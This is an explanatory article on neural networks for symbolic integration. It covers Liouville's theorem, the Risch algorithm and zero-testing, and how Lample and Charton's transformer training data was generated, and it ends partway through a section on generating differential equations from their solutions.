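# Neural networks that solve integrals and differential equations, and what they show about learned and rule-based reasoning

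## How symbolic programs integrate

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. For 2x·cos(x²), the answer is sin(x²) plus any constant. Numerical integration would return a number instead. Computer programs have done symbolic integration since the 1960s. Current ones, such as Mathematica, Maple and SymPy, are computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas exactly using programmed rules and algorithms.

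Lample and Charton (2019), both at Facebook AI Research, took a different approach in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. They trained a neural network to write down integrals and solutions of differential equations (equations that relate an unknown function to its derivatives). They gave it no rules of calculus, only tens of millions of problems paired with answers. The network outscored Mathematica on their test set of integrals, but that result leaves open whether it had learned calculus or only patterns specific to one collection of problems.

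Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, call guaranteed exact computation the "unique selling point" of computer algebra. A trained network offers no such guarantee. However, computer algebra systems still fail to solve some solvable integrals, partly because the mathematics is hard and partly because nobody has finished the programming.

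### Differentiation by rule, integration by search

An antiderivative of a function f is a function F whose derivative is f, and "integral" will mean the same thing unless limits of integration appear. An elementary function is any function one can write with constants and a variable, using arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses, nested to any depth. "Closed form" is a looser term for a finite formula that uses an agreed set of functions, usually the elementary ones. Some systems use a larger set. For example, FriCAS, an open-source computer algebra system, can also return integrals in terms of error functions, elliptic integrals and a few other named functions.

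A function can have an antiderivative without having an elementary one. For example, e^(x²) is continuous, so the area under its curve defines an antiderivative, but that antiderivative has no elementary formula.

Differentiation has one rule for each way of combining functions, and each rule requires only the derivatives of smaller pieces. For example, the product rule reduces differentiating sin(x²)·log x to differentiating sin(x²) and log x. The chain rule handles sin(x²), and the result is 2x·cos(x²)·log x + sin(x²)/x. The procedure always ends, and the derivative of an elementary function is always elementary.

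Integration has no product rule or chain rule that gives the integral of any product or composition from the integrals of its parts. Running the product rule for derivatives backwards gives integration by parts, which replaces one integral with another that may be harder. Running the chain rule backwards gives substitution, which helps when the integrand contains the derivative of the inner function as a factor. A student tries these methods in turn, and if they all fail, the student still doesn't know whether an answer exists.

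In *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, Desmond (2026) measured how rarely a problem has an answer of similar size. He listed all distinct functions up to a given size, counting each operator, variable and constant as one unit, then differentiated them and counted how many derivatives were also on the list. With arithmetic, powers, square roots and exponentials, the share was 2.9% at size nine. Adding the logarithm raised it to 8.3%, because the derivative of log f is f'/f, which often contains no logarithm and is quite likely to be on the list. These percentages are shares of answers, and several answers can have the same problem, so the share of problems with an answer on the list is the same or lower. An elementary antiderivative too long for the list also counts as missing.

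### Liouville's theorem, and a test that settles two cases

What makes the search manageable is a theorem that Joseph Liouville proved in the 1830s. If an elementary function f has an elementary antiderivative at all, then f has the form

f = v' + c₁·u₁'/u₁ + … + cₙ·uₙ'/uₙ

where the c's are constants, and v and the u's are combinations, by arithmetic alone, of the ingredients of f: the variable and whatever exponentials, logarithms and roots f already contains. The antiderivative is then v + c₁·log u₁ + … + cₙ·log uₙ. In the terms of *Generalization of Risch's Algorithm to Special Functions* (2013), v is the rational part of the integral and the sum of logarithms is the logarithmic part.

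The restriction follows from how differentiation affects each kind of function. Differentiating an exponential or a root leaves an expression that still contains it. A logarithm disappears only when it is a separate term multiplied by a constant, so logarithms of this kind are the only new functions an antiderivative can contain. Trigonometric functions follow the same rule if the constants can be complex numbers, because sines and cosines are then combinations of exponentials, and the inverse tangent can be written using logarithms.

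For one family of integrands the theorem becomes a test that fits on a line. Let f and g be rational functions, meaning ratios of polynomials, with f not zero and g not constant. Conrad, in *Impossibility theorems for elementary integration*, derives the following from Liouville's theorem: f·e^g has an elementary antiderivative if and only if some rational function h satisfies

f = h' + g'·h

One direction follows from the product rule, since the derivative of h·e^g is (h' + g'·h)·e^g. For the other direction, the derivative of s·e^(kg) is (s' + k·g'·s)·e^(kg), which has the same power of e^g, so only a first-power term in the antiderivative can produce the first power in the integrand. New logarithms involving e^g would leave denominators that nothing else could cancel.

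For x·e^(x²), f = x and g = x², so the equation is x = h' + 2xh. The constant h = ½ solves it, so the antiderivative is ½·e^(x²).

Without the factor x, the integrand is e^(x²) and the equation becomes 1 = h' + 2xh. If h is a nonzero polynomial of degree n, then 2xh has degree n + 1 and h' has a lower degree, so the right side has degree n + 1 and cannot equal the constant 1. If h is a fraction in lowest terms with a nonconstant denominator, that denominator is zero at some number z, possibly complex. Near z, h grows like 1/(x − z)^m for some integer m ≥ 1, and h' grows faster, like 1/(x − z)^(m+1). Since 2xh grows no faster than h, it cannot cancel the growth of h', so the right side grows without bound near z and cannot equal 1. Therefore no such h satisfies the equation, and e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative.

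Conrad gives this argument for e^(−x²), which changes only a sign, and Churchill (2006) proves the result for e^(x²) itself in *Liouville's Theorem on Integration in Terms of Elementary Functions*. The same test shows that e^x/x has no elementary antiderivative, because a rational function h would have to satisfy 1/x = h' + h. Any such h would need a denominator, and near a root z of that denominator, h' would grow at least as fast as 1/(x − z)², which 1/x never does.

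So a single factor of x makes the difference between an easy homework problem and an impossible one, and a reader can't tell this from how the two formulas look.

### The Risch algorithm

At the end of the 1960s, Robert Risch turned Liouville's theorem into an algorithm. Given an elementary function, the algorithm determines whether it has an elementary integral and, if so, computes one (*Complete Reduction for Derivatives in a Transcendental Liouvillian Extension*, 2026).

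The program starts by sorting the parts of the integrand into a tower of levels. SciML's *Transcendental Function Integration*, the documentation of an open-source integration package, gives the example e^(x²)·log x. The bottom level holds the rational functions of x. The next level adds log x as a new symbol with derivative 1/x, and the top level adds e^(x²) with derivative 2x·e^(x²). The program can then treat log x and e^(x²) as letters with known derivatives, which turns the calculus problem into one about polynomials and fractions in those letters.

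The algorithm next splits the integrand into a polynomial in the topmost letter and a proper fraction, and integrates each separately. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) outlines this split. Liouville's theorem determines the form of the answer for each part, as two small cases show, with t standing for log x.

For example, the integrand log x is the polynomial t. Integration can raise the power of t by at most one, so the antiderivative must have the form b·t² + p·t + q, where b is a constant and p and q are rational functions. Setting its derivative equal to t gives two equations, p' + 2b/x = 1 and q' + p/x = 0. If b were not zero, p would have to contain a logarithm, which a rational function cannot. So b = 0, p = x and q = −x, and the antiderivative is x·log x − x.

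With t = log x, the function 1/log x becomes 1/t. A single t in the denominator can come only from a term c·log t, whose derivative is c/(x·t). To match 1/t, c would have to equal x, but c must be a constant. This proves that 1/log x has no elementary antiderivative, and the algorithm stops. For 1/(x·log x), the same comparison gives c = 1, so log(log x) is an antiderivative.

When the top letter is an exponential, the polynomial part leads to the equation f = h' + g'·h from before. It is called the Risch differential equation because, according to *Differential Galois Theory and non-Integrability of Planar Polynomial Vector Fields* (2017), Risch was the first to give an algorithm for deciding whether it has a rational solution. The method is to bound the denominator and degree of h, which leaves a set of linear equations in finitely many unknown coefficients. In taller towers the coefficients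 contain letters from lower floors, and the algorithm calls itself one floor down until only rational functions of x remain, which always have elementary antiderivatives.

The rest of the algorithm is harder. Lample and Charton mention that its complete description takes more than 100 pages, and much of the difficulty comes from roots. When the integrand has no roots, one can read the candidates for new logarithms off the factors of its denominator, apart from some special cases. This doesn't work when there are roots. Blake (2026), in *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions*, gives the example of 1/√(x² + 1), whose antiderivative is log(x + √(x² + 1)). The expression inside that logarithm does not appear as a factor anywhere in the integrand. Finding such expressions in general, or proving that none exist, takes algebraic geometry. In 1993 the number theorist Henri Cohen posted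 the integrand x/√(x⁴ + 10x² − 96x − 71), which has a long elementary antiderivative but would have no elementary antiderivative if the 71 were changed to 72.

This is why systems implement the algorithm only in part. Wolfram's *New Methods for Computing Algebraic Integrals* (2021) describes Mathematica's implementation as near-complete for the transcendental case (exponentials and logarithms without roots). FriCAS probably implements the most of any open-source system. Its developers rewrote the transcendental part in 2014 to remove every gap they knew of, but they list a large part of the theory for roots as unimplemented. No system implements the whole algorithm, according to *Risch Algorithm* in the online encyclopedia MathWorld.

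Because of these gaps, an unevaluated integral means different things in different programs. FriCAS stops with an error when it reaches an unimplemented part of the algorithm, so if it returns an integral unevaluated, it has classified that integral as non-elementary. SymPy returns an integral unevaluated when it has run out of methods to try.

### Tables, rules and guessed forms

Symbolic systems combine whatever part of Risch's algorithm they have with quicker methods. The oldest is the table of known integrals, which was in print by the early nineteenth century. A rule collection extends the table from single integrals to patterns. Each rule has a pattern, a condition and a replacement. For example, one rule replaces the integral of x^m with x^(m+1)/(m+1), provided m is not −1. Rubi (rule-based integration) consists of about 6,700 such rules arranged as a decision tree. Many of them replace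 an integral with a simpler one, which further rules then solve. Rubi takes 13 steps to integrate x·sec x·(2 + x·tan x), a problem in its test suite, although the answer is only x²/cos x.

The other common shortcut is the Risch–Norman method, which skips the level-by-level recursion. In Blake's description, the program guesses the denominator of the answer and the logarithms that may occur, limits the degree of the numerator, and solves a linear system for the coefficients. For x²·e^x, the program might guess (a·x² + b·x + c)·e^x. The derivative of this guess is (a·x² + (2a + b)·x + b + c)·e^x, and matching coefficients gives a = 1, b = −2 and c = 2. Any solution of the system gives an antiderivative, but if there is no solution, the guess may have been too narrow. Blake constructs integrands with nested logarithms whose antiderivatives exceed the degree limit that programs traditionally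 use. A failure therefore doesn't prove that an integral has no elementary answer unless someone has shown that the guess covers every possibility for that class of integrands.

According to Desmond, most mixed systems, including Mathematica, Maple and SymPy, try a variant of Risch–Norman first and use other strategies if it fails. The newer integration package of SciML (2025) similarly combines a Risch implementation with a rule-based one and switches between them automatically.

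Desmond's lists are a fair test of this mixture of methods because each integrand was made by differentiating a known function, so it has a known answer. Out of 49,538 integrands with exponentials, logarithms, powers and roots, SymPy solved 95.1% and Mathematica 95.9%, with three minutes per attempt. Both failed on 503. More time and other settings reduced that to 232, of which FriCAS solved 218 and Rubi none. Rubi does far better on the textbook forms its rules target, missing only 134 of the 72,401 problems in its own test suite. Across all of Desmond's lists, there were three integrals that none of the six programs tried could solve. One has the antiderivative e^x·√(x + e^(−x)), which contains a root of an expression containing an exponential, the combination where implementations of Risch's algorithm are least complete. Desmond remarks that a person can guess these answers with a little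 trial and error, and that current language models find them too.

### Deciding whether an expression is zero

All of these methods depend on recognising when an expression equals zero, which can be harder than it looks. If a polynomial's leading coefficient is written as √2·√3 − √6, for example, a program that doesn't recognise it as zero will get the degree wrong, along with every later step that depends on it. Checking an answer raises the same problem. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, a review of Lample and Charton's work, notes that differentiating the proposed antiderivative is easy, while determining that the result minus the integrand simplifies to 0 is "hard in principle but often reasonably straightforward in practice".

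"Hard in principle" refers to a theorem that Daniel Richardson published in 1968. Laczkovich (2025), in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, states it for the real functions built from the constants 1, π and log 2 and the functions x, sin x and e^x by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. No algorithm can decide, for every function in this class, whether it takes a positive value anywhere, and none can decide whether it has a real root. Later work showed that the theorem still holds for smaller classes, built without the exponential, log 2 and eventually π.

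The result about zero also requires the absolute value. For any function A in the class, A + |A| equals 2A where A is positive and 0 everywhere else. This sum is zero everywhere exactly when A is never positive, so a program that could always recognise zero could also decide the question that Richardson proved undecidable. Hence no algorithm can tell, for every expression made from these functions and the absolute value, whether it is identically zero. MathWorld gives the theorem in this form.

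Davis's short version leaves out the absolute value and speaks of elementary expressions in general, which is a little too strong. Elementary functions in Conrad's sense are analytic, so they have no corner like the one |x| has at 0, and nobody knows whether a universal zero test exists for them. But under the usual convention that a square root is non-negative, √(u²) is |u|, so a program that follows this convention has the absolute value in its language even if nobody added it. Lample and Charton follow the convention and do not simplify √((x − 1)²) to x − 1, because x − 1 may be negative.

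A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gets every case right. Most cases that come up are manageable, and systems handle them by simplifying expressions, which means rewriting them in shorter or more standard forms. Systems sometimes rely on unproved mathematics. For example, FriCAS's method for finding hidden relations among constants is correct if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory limits the algebraic relations possible between numbers and their exponentials.

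On some problems, a solver can be only as good as its simplifier. Davis's example is the integral of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), which looks hard but simplifies to the integral of 1. When a simplifier is used to check answers, a weak one can fail to confirm a correct answer, which is then counted as wrong. Evaluating the two formulas being compared at many points helps. Desmond compares functions at 60 random points, computing to 50 digits. A clear difference at one point proves that the formulas are unequal, while agreement at all 60 is very strong evidence that they are equal, but not proof.

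### A network that learns from examples

Lample and Charton treated integration as a kind of machine translation, from integrand to antiderivative. They used a transformer, by then the standard architecture for translating languages, and did not program any of the methods above into it.

A transformer turns one sequence of symbols into another. Each symbol, or token, is an operator such as +, a function name such as sin, the variable x, or a digit. The network replaces every token with a list of several hundred numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every list with a weighted mixture of the others. The network recalculates these weights for each input. After a few layers, the list for sin depends on what is inside its brackets and what multiplies it. A second stack of layers produces the answer one token at a time.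 At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the problem and the answer so far. The simplest method is to take the most probable token every time. A common alternative is beam search, which extends several partial answers at once.

The network's millions of weights and other internal numbers start out random. Each training step presents a problem with its recorded answer, measures how much probability the network gave to each correct next token, and adjusts all the internal numbers slightly to raise that probability. Over millions of pairs, the network learns to write answers like the recorded ones. Training never differentiates the network's output to check it against the integrand. Even a correct antiderivative counts as an error during training if it is in an unexpected form, because its tokens differ from those of the recorded answer.

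There was some reason to expect this to work. Lample and Charton point out that anyone who recognises the pattern y·y'/√(y² + 1) knows that the antiderivative will contain √(y² + 1), whatever y is, and that the pattern gets harder to recognise as y gets longer. Transformers are good at spotting patterns in long sequences. However, Risch's algorithm can also prove that e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative, whereas a network trained only to write antiderivatives will write one anyway, which a separate check must then reject.

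What such a network can recognize depends on its training distribution, meaning the kinds of problems in the training data and how often each kind occurs. A program generated this data, so its settings determined which problems the network was trained on. Lample and Charton's program built random functions from x and the nonzero integers between −5 and 5, with at most 15 operators in each. Every integrand in the training data had an elementary antiderivative.

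## Writing formulas as sequences and generating integrals with known answers

A transformer takes sequences of tokens as input, so formulas must first be written as sequences. Training also requires millions of solved problems, far more than any textbook or test suite contains. Lample and Charton therefore had to choose a notation for formulas and write a program that generates integrals with their answers.

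### Trees and prefix notation

Every formula can be written as a tree. Each operator or function is a node with its operands on branches below it, and the leaves are numbers, constants or variables. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the first addition is done last, so it goes at the top. Its left operand is 2 and its right operand is the multiplication, which has 3 on its left and the addition 5 + 2 on its right. The tree needs no brackets because placing 5 + 2 below the multiplication shows that this addition is done first.

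Prefix notation turns the tree into a sequence by writing each operator before its operands:

+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

A reader can recover the formula from the sequence by knowing only how many operands each symbol takes. The first + takes two, 2 and the expression that starts at ×. The × takes 3 and the sum of 5 and 2. No other tree gives this sequence. It has seven symbols, while ordinary notation needs nine because it includes two brackets.

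Lample and Charton write each integer as a sign followed by its decimal digits, so 2354 becomes five tokens (a plus sign, 2, 3, 5, 4) and −34 becomes three. This sign is a different token from the addition operator. Ten digits and two signs are enough to write any integer, whereas a network with one token per integer could write only the integers on its list. Writing out signs and digits makes sequences longer. Even 2 takes two tokens, so the example above is really 11 tokens long.

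The digits matter because the network has to write exact answers. In *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2025) use a network that only has to choose an integration method, so they discard most of the digits. They keep 0, 1 and 2, and replace other one-digit numbers with one placeholder, two-digit numbers with another and longer numbers with a third. They keep the small numbers because these can change the method. For example, x + 1 and (x + 1)^(−1) have very different integrals.

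A few conventions ensure that each formula has only one tree. Sums such as 2 + 3 + 5 group from the right, and −x becomes −1 × x. The tree represents how a formula is written, not its value, so 2 + 3, 3 + 2 and 5 have different trees, and log 0 has a tree even though it is undefined.

### Evidence on prefix notation

Lample and Charton chose prefix notation because it is shorter. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* that Lample and Charton reported no comparison with ordinary notation.

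Two of those critics, Piotrowski and Urban, made the comparison on another task. In *Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), they trained networks to pick the known facts that an automatic theorem prover would need for a given theorem. Prefix notation cut the average input from 81 tokens to 39. In the best setting, however, the prover succeeded on 27% of the 310 test theorems with prefix notation and 29% with the standard one, a difference of about six theorems. The experiment covered five ways of ordering the facts in the training examples, and prefix notation did better in the three with the worst overall results.

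Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, object that prefix notation separates operators from their operands. For example, (a + b) × c becomes × + a b c, where three symbols separate × from c. They trained four transformers and four LSTMs on integrals. An LSTM is an older design that reads tokens one at a time and updates a memory. Some of the networks read an operator and its two operands as a single unit. This raised the transformer's score from 97.48% to 97.73%, or about six more problems in a test set of 2,425, but lowered the LSTM's score from 98.80% to 98.14%. Putting the integrand's operators after their operands also lowered the LSTM's score, to 97.98%.

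The best network in the study used prefix notation, which the study criticises. None of the eight networks used ordinary notation with brackets, and the dataset had only 12,122 pairs. Shafiq and colleagues cite this work for the view that prefix notation does not suit transformers, but a difference of a quarter of a percentage point is weak evidence for that. Distance between tokens should also matter less in a transformer than in an LSTM, because attention can connect any two tokens directly.

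A network could also take the tree itself as input. Lample and Charton decided against this because networks that turn trees into trees are more complicated and much slower. Barket and colleagues found that tree-based networks did better than sequence-based ones at choosing an integration method, where the output is only a ranking. None of these studies shows that prefix notation makes a network better at integration than ordinary notation. It does reduce the computation needed for training, because it gives shorter sequences and the work of attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

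### Drawing and counting random formulas

A program that makes training data has to generate random formulas by picking a random tree shape and then filling in the operators and leaves. The obvious ways of picking a shape favour some shapes over others.

A tree with three operators that each take two operands can have five shapes. One is balanced, with an operator on each side below the top one, and the other four are chains, in which the operators sit one below another. A simple program might fill the empty positions from left to right, tossing a coin at each to choose between an operator and a leaf, and ignoring the coin only when the tree would otherwise get the wrong number of operators. This program produces the balanced tree only if it puts an operator to the left of the top one (probability 1/2) and then leaves in both positions below that operator (probability 1/4), after which the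 last operator must go on the right. The balanced tree therefore has a probability of 1/8, while three of the four chains each have a probability of 1/4. A uniform draw would give every shape a probability of 1/5.

Lample and Charton correct this by counting before choosing. Let D(e, n) be the number of ways to complete a tree with e empty positions and n operators still to place. If the next position gets a leaf, e − 1 positions and n operators remain. If it gets an operator, that fills one position and opens two, leaving e + 1 positions and n − 1 operators. So

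D(e, n) = D(e − 1, n) + D(e + 1, n − 1)

where D(e, 0) = 1, because only leaves are left to place, and D(0, n) = 0 for n > 0, because the operators have nowhere to go. In the example, two positions and two operators remain below the top operator, and D(2, 2) = D(1, 2) + D(3, 1) = 2 + 3 = 5. The program should therefore choose a leaf with probability 2/5 and an operator with probability 3/5. Two of the five trees start with a leaf and three with an operator, so if the program makes its later choices in the same way, each tree gets probability 1/5. Functions with one operand, such as sin, add a term D(e, n − 1) to the formula. The published algorithm draws the position of the next operator in one step, which gives the same probabilities.

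The number of possible formulas can be calculated similarly. The 2019 settings allow 15 functions of one operand (the exponential, the logarithm, the square root, and the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions with their inverses), 4 operators with two operands (+, −, × and /) and 11 leaf values (x and ten integers).

- With no operator, there are 11 formulas, one for each leaf.
- With one operator, there are 15 × 11 = 165 formulas such as sin x and 4 × 11 × 11 = 484 such as x + 3, which makes 649.
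- With two, the top node is either a function applied to one of those 649, giving 15 × 649 = 9,735, or a two-operand operator with a leaf on one side and one of the 649 on the other, giving 4 × 2 × 11 × 649 = 57,112. The total is 66,847.

In general, if Eₙ is the number of formulas with n operators, then

Eₙ = 15·Eₙ₋₁ + 4·(E₀·Eₙ₋₁ + E₁·Eₙ₋₂ + … + Eₙ₋₁·E₀)

For three operators, this gives 8,570,045 formulas. Lample and Charton also give a quicker formula that uses only the two previous counts, but one of its coefficients should be squared, and as printed it gives 8,604,117.5 for three operators. The error does not change the conclusion that training examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible formulas. Lample and Charton estimate about 10³⁴ formulas with up to 15 operators, so even 40 million training examples would be fewer than one in 10²⁶.

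That comparison exaggerates how much mathematics is missing from the training data. Of the 649 formulas with one operator, 550 are constants, and many longer formulas are different ways of writing the same function.

Choosing each shape with equal probability does not make every formula equally likely. Formulas with one operator have two possible shapes. If each shape is chosen half the time, sin x, one of 165 formulas with its shape, has a probability of 1/330, while x + 3, one of 484, has a probability of 1/968. Lample and Charton describe a variant that removes this difference by including the choices of operators and leaves in the count D(e, n).

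### Three ways to make a solved integral

**Forward generation** draws a random function, integrates it with SymPy, a computer algebra system, and keeps the function and its integral if SymPy finds one. For example, x(x + 4)/(x + 2) equals x + 2 − 4/(x + 2), so its integral is x²/2 + 2x − 4·log(x + 2). The program discards functions such as log(log x), which have no elementary antiderivative, and functions whose elementary antiderivatives SymPy fails to find. The data therefore represents only problems that SymPy can already solve. The method is also slow, because integrating long formulas takes time and many attempts fail.

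In **backward generation**, a program draws a random function, differentiates it, and records the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. For example, differentiating x·tan²x gives the problem (2x/cos²x + tan x)·tan x. Differentiation is fast and always succeeds, so every function drawn gives a problem with a known answer, and the data can include integrals that no existing program can solve. Lample and Charton also started from solutions to generate differential equations.

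Backward generation almost never produces some simple problems, such as the integral of x³·sin x. The antiderivative is −x³·cos x + 3x²·sin x + 6x·cos x − 6·sin x, which has 15 operators. Backward generation would have to draw exactly these four terms and coefficients, because changing any one of them would add terms to the problem.

**Generation by integration by parts** can reach such problems without a computer algebra system to integrate them. The program draws two functions F and G and computes their derivatives f and g. The product rule then gives

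∫F·g = F·G − ∫f·G

If f·G is already in the collection, its antiderivative is known, and the formula gives the antiderivative of F·g. Suppose the program draws F = x and G = −cos x. Then f = 1 and g = sin x. The product f·G is −cos x, and if the collection contains its antiderivative, −sin x, the program can calculate

∫x·sin x = −x·cos x + sin x

and add this pair to the collection. The new pair is then available for later draws. With F = x²/2 and G = sin x, the product f·G is x·sin x, so the program obtains the antiderivative of (x²/2)·cos x as well. Continuing in this way, it can get as far as x¹⁰·sin x. The same formula also works in the other direction: when the collection contains F·g, the program can infer the antiderivative of f·G. If it contains neither, the program draws two new functions.

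### Cleaning the data

Randomly generated formulas can be needlessly long, so Lample and Charton simplify them before training. The formulas 2 + (x + 3) and 3 + (2 + x) both become x + 5, log(e^(x+3)) becomes x + 3, and cos²x + sin²x becomes 1. This shortens the sequences and reduces the number of ways to write the same function, so the network does not have to learn to answer x + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 instead of x + 5.

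The program also evaluates every part of a formula that does not contain x. It discards the whole formula if any result is infinite or not a real number, as with log 0 or √(−2). Finally, it drops any formula longer than 512 tokens.

Random generation would hardly ever produce a disguised constant like Davis's sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), and if it did, simplification would replace it with 1. A network trained on this data therefore gets almost no practice at recognizing complicated integrands that reduce to simple ones.

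### How each method affects length

The three methods produced datasets with very different lengths, which Lample and Charton report in tokens:

| | Forward | Backward | By parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 20 million | 40 million | 20 million |
| Average problem length | 18.9 | 70.2 | 17.5 |
| Average answer length | 49.6 | 21.3 | 26.4 |
| Longest problem | 69 | 450 | 226 |
| Longest answer | 508 | 75 | 206 |

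Backward problems are long because differentiation repeats parts of the original expression. Each factor appears twice under the product rule, once as itself and once as its derivative. The chain rule keeps the outer function's argument and adds the argument's derivative as a new factor. In the example above, the answer x·tan²x takes 7 tokens in prefix notation, and the problem takes 16.

Forward generation has the opposite bias, toward short problems with long answers. Integrating a product such as x³·sin x can produce several terms, which makes the answer longer than the problem. Long random functions rarely have an elementary antiderivative that SymPy can find, so most of the problems left in the data are short. The longest forward answer is just under the 512-token limit, which suggests that the limit removed some longer ones.

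These are properties of the generators, but a network can easily learn them as if they were properties of integration. A network trained only on backward pairs learns that integrating a formula makes it shorter. This is usually false for forward problems, and such a network solved at most 27.5% of them.

To reduce the bias, Lample and Charton mixed the datasets. They argue that backward pairs and pairs made using integration by parts together represent the range of problems better than either does alone, without requiring outside integration software. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* questions whether mixing removes the bias, since a network might just learn both patterns. Problem length would make them easy to tell apart, because a 300-token problem in the mixture almost certainly came from the backward generator and has a short answer. The mixture contains hardly any long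 problems with long answers.

To measure the imbalance, the same paper counts a pair as close if its problem and answer differ by fewer than 10 tokens. In samples of 10,000 pairs, 9% of the backward pairs were close, compared with 29% of the forward pairs and 65% of those made with integration by parts. Short formulas are more likely to count as close because they have less room to differ, which explains some of the higher share for integration by parts. Another weakness of that method is repetition. Piotrowski and colleagues found that most of its test problems matched a training problem except for constants and signs.

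### Building the answer in Liouville's form

Length is only one of the gaps. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, describe a kind of integrand that backward generation almost never produces. Suppose the random answer is 1/log x + 1/log²x. Its derivative is

−1/(x·log²x) − 2/(x·log³x)

In these denominators, log x always has a power of at least 2, because differentiating a fraction raises the power in its denominator by one. A term with a single log x in the denominator, such as 1/(x·log x), needs log(log x) in the answer, as in the earlier Risch example. A random formula often contains a logarithm but rarely contains both a fraction and the logarithm of that fraction's denominator. Yet Liouville's theorem leads us to expect this mixture, because its formula for the integral has a rational part and a logarithmic part.

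Barket, England and Gerhard have built two generators on this theory. The earlier one, in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, uses the Risch algorithm to construct integrands that are certain to have an elementary antiderivative. It fixes a denominator, leaves the numerators unknown, and works out which numerators the algorithm would accept. With t standing for log x, one of the paper's examples has the denominator (t + 1)(t − 3)(t² + 1). The program splits the unknown integrand into

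a/(t + 1) + b/(t − 3) + (c·t + d)/(t² + 1)

where a, b, c and d are rational functions of x. By the same reasoning as for a single log x, the first fraction must come from a constant times log(t + 1), so a is a constant divided by x. The same turns out to hold for b, c and d. Any four constants C₁ to C₄ now give a solvable problem, with the antiderivative

C₁·log(log x + 1) + C₂·log(log x − 3) + (C₃/2)·log(log²x + 1) + C₄·arctan(log x)

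The program has more freedom when the denominator has a repeated factor. If the denominator contains (t + x)², for example, the answer can include h/(t + x) for any rational function h of x. The program can draw h at random and control how long the problem and the answer become.

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from this generator, 86% had two formulas of similar length. After the researchers replaced every integer with the same placeholder, 97% of the pairs were still unique. The repeats came from denominators without repeated factors, where only the constants can vary. One third of the sample were polynomials in a logarithm or exponential, and the researchers concede that the method is no better than backward generation for these.

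It also leaves out roots, and its fractions can involve only one logarithm or exponential at a time. Factors of degree three or more in t cause trouble because the program has to solve cubic or higher equations, and the formulas for their solutions become enormous.

The 2024 generator avoids solving equations altogether. Like backward generation, it draws an answer and differentiates it, but it draws the answer in the form that Liouville's theorem prescribes. Using x and t = log x as ingredients, one run could go like this:

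1. Draw a denominator, t².
2. Draw a numerator, t + 1.
3. Choose a factor of the denominator and add a constant multiple of its logarithm, here log t.
4. Add logarithms of other expressions, or none, as in this case.
5. Differentiate the result.

The answer is 1/log x + 1/log²x + log(log x), and the problem is

1/(x·log x) − 1/(x·log²x) − 2/(x·log³x)

which includes the single log x that backward generation tends to miss.

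The program can also put each side over a common denominator. The problem then shrinks to (log²x − log x − 2)/(x·log³x), because its three fractions share most of their denominators. The answer grows to (log²x·log(log x) + log x + 1)/log²x, because log(log x) had no denominator and must now be multiplied by log²x. Problems generated backward are usually too long relative to their answers, so both changes help balance the lengths.

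Barket and colleagues found that this generator's problems are still longer than its answers overall, but the gap is much smaller than with ordinary backward generation. In a sample of 100,000 integrands, no two matched when coefficients were ignored. The method also handles higher powers, several logarithms and exponentials at once, and special functions, because it only has to differentiate them.

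No generator yet produces pairs that fall between the short problems with long answers from forward generation and the more balanced pairs from the Liouville generator. Disguised constants like Davis's are also still very unlikely to appear. Another generator uses substitution, starting from a known integral and replacing x with another function. For example, log x has the antiderivative x·log x − x. Replacing x with sin x in the antiderivative gives the answer sin x·log(sin x) − sin x, and differentiating that gives the problem cos x·log(sin x). This method is easy to run, but its output resembles the integrals it started from.

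It is also unclear whether balanced lengths are the right target. Barket and colleagues suggest that pairs of similar length are arguably more common in practice. To keep their problems realistic, they avoid deeply nested functions, relying on Gerhard's experience of what users usually need at Maplesoft, which makes Maple. But the problems in Maplesoft's own test suite, which grew partly out of users' requests and bug reports, are less balanced. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* reports an average of 2.59 operands for the integrand and 6.52 for the answer across the 8,174 test problems where both are elementary. Operand counts are a rough measure of size, and a test suite is not a random sample of what people want to integrate. Still, these problems look more like the short questions and long answers of forward generation than like balanced pairs.

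## Generating differential equations from their solutions

A differential equation for an unknown function y is first-order if its highest derivative is y'. Its solutions usually form a family with one arbitrary constant. For example, y' = y has the solutions y = c·eˣ. A second-order equation has y'' as its highest derivative, and its solutions usually have two constants. Integration is the special case y' = f(x), where the constant is added to the answer.

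Lample and Charton generated all their training data for differential equations by having a program pick a family of solutions and compute an equation that every member satisfies. For integrals, the program only had to differentiate the answer, but a differential equation has to hold for every value of the constant c in its family of solutions. The derivative of x·log(c/x), for example, still contains c, so the program also has to eliminate it.

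### Eliminating one constant

The program takes four steps:

1. Draw a random function of x and replace one leaf of its tree with c.
2. Set y equal to this function and solve for c, which gives c = F(x, y) for some formula F.
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to x, treating y as a function of x. The constant c becomes 0.
4. Simplify, and divide out any factor that is always positive.

In symbols, the third step gives

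∂F/∂x + y'·∂F/∂y = 0

where ∂F/∂x is the derivative of F when y stays fixed, and ∂F/∂y is the derivative when x stays fixed.

Suppose the solution is y = x·log(c/x). Dividing by x and taking exponentials gives e^(y/x) = c/x, so c = x·e^(y/x). By the product and chain rules, differentiating this gives

0 = e^(y/x) + x·e^(y/x)·(y'/x − y/x²) = e^(y/x)·(1 + y' − y/x)

The exponential is always positive, so the bracket must be 0. Multiplying it by x gives the equation xy' − y + x = 0.

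Substitution confirms that y = x·log(c/x) solves xy' − y + x = 0 for any value of c. The derivative y' is log(c/x) − 1, so xy' = x·log(c/x) − x = y − x. The training pair has the equation as the problem and x·log(c/x) as the answer.

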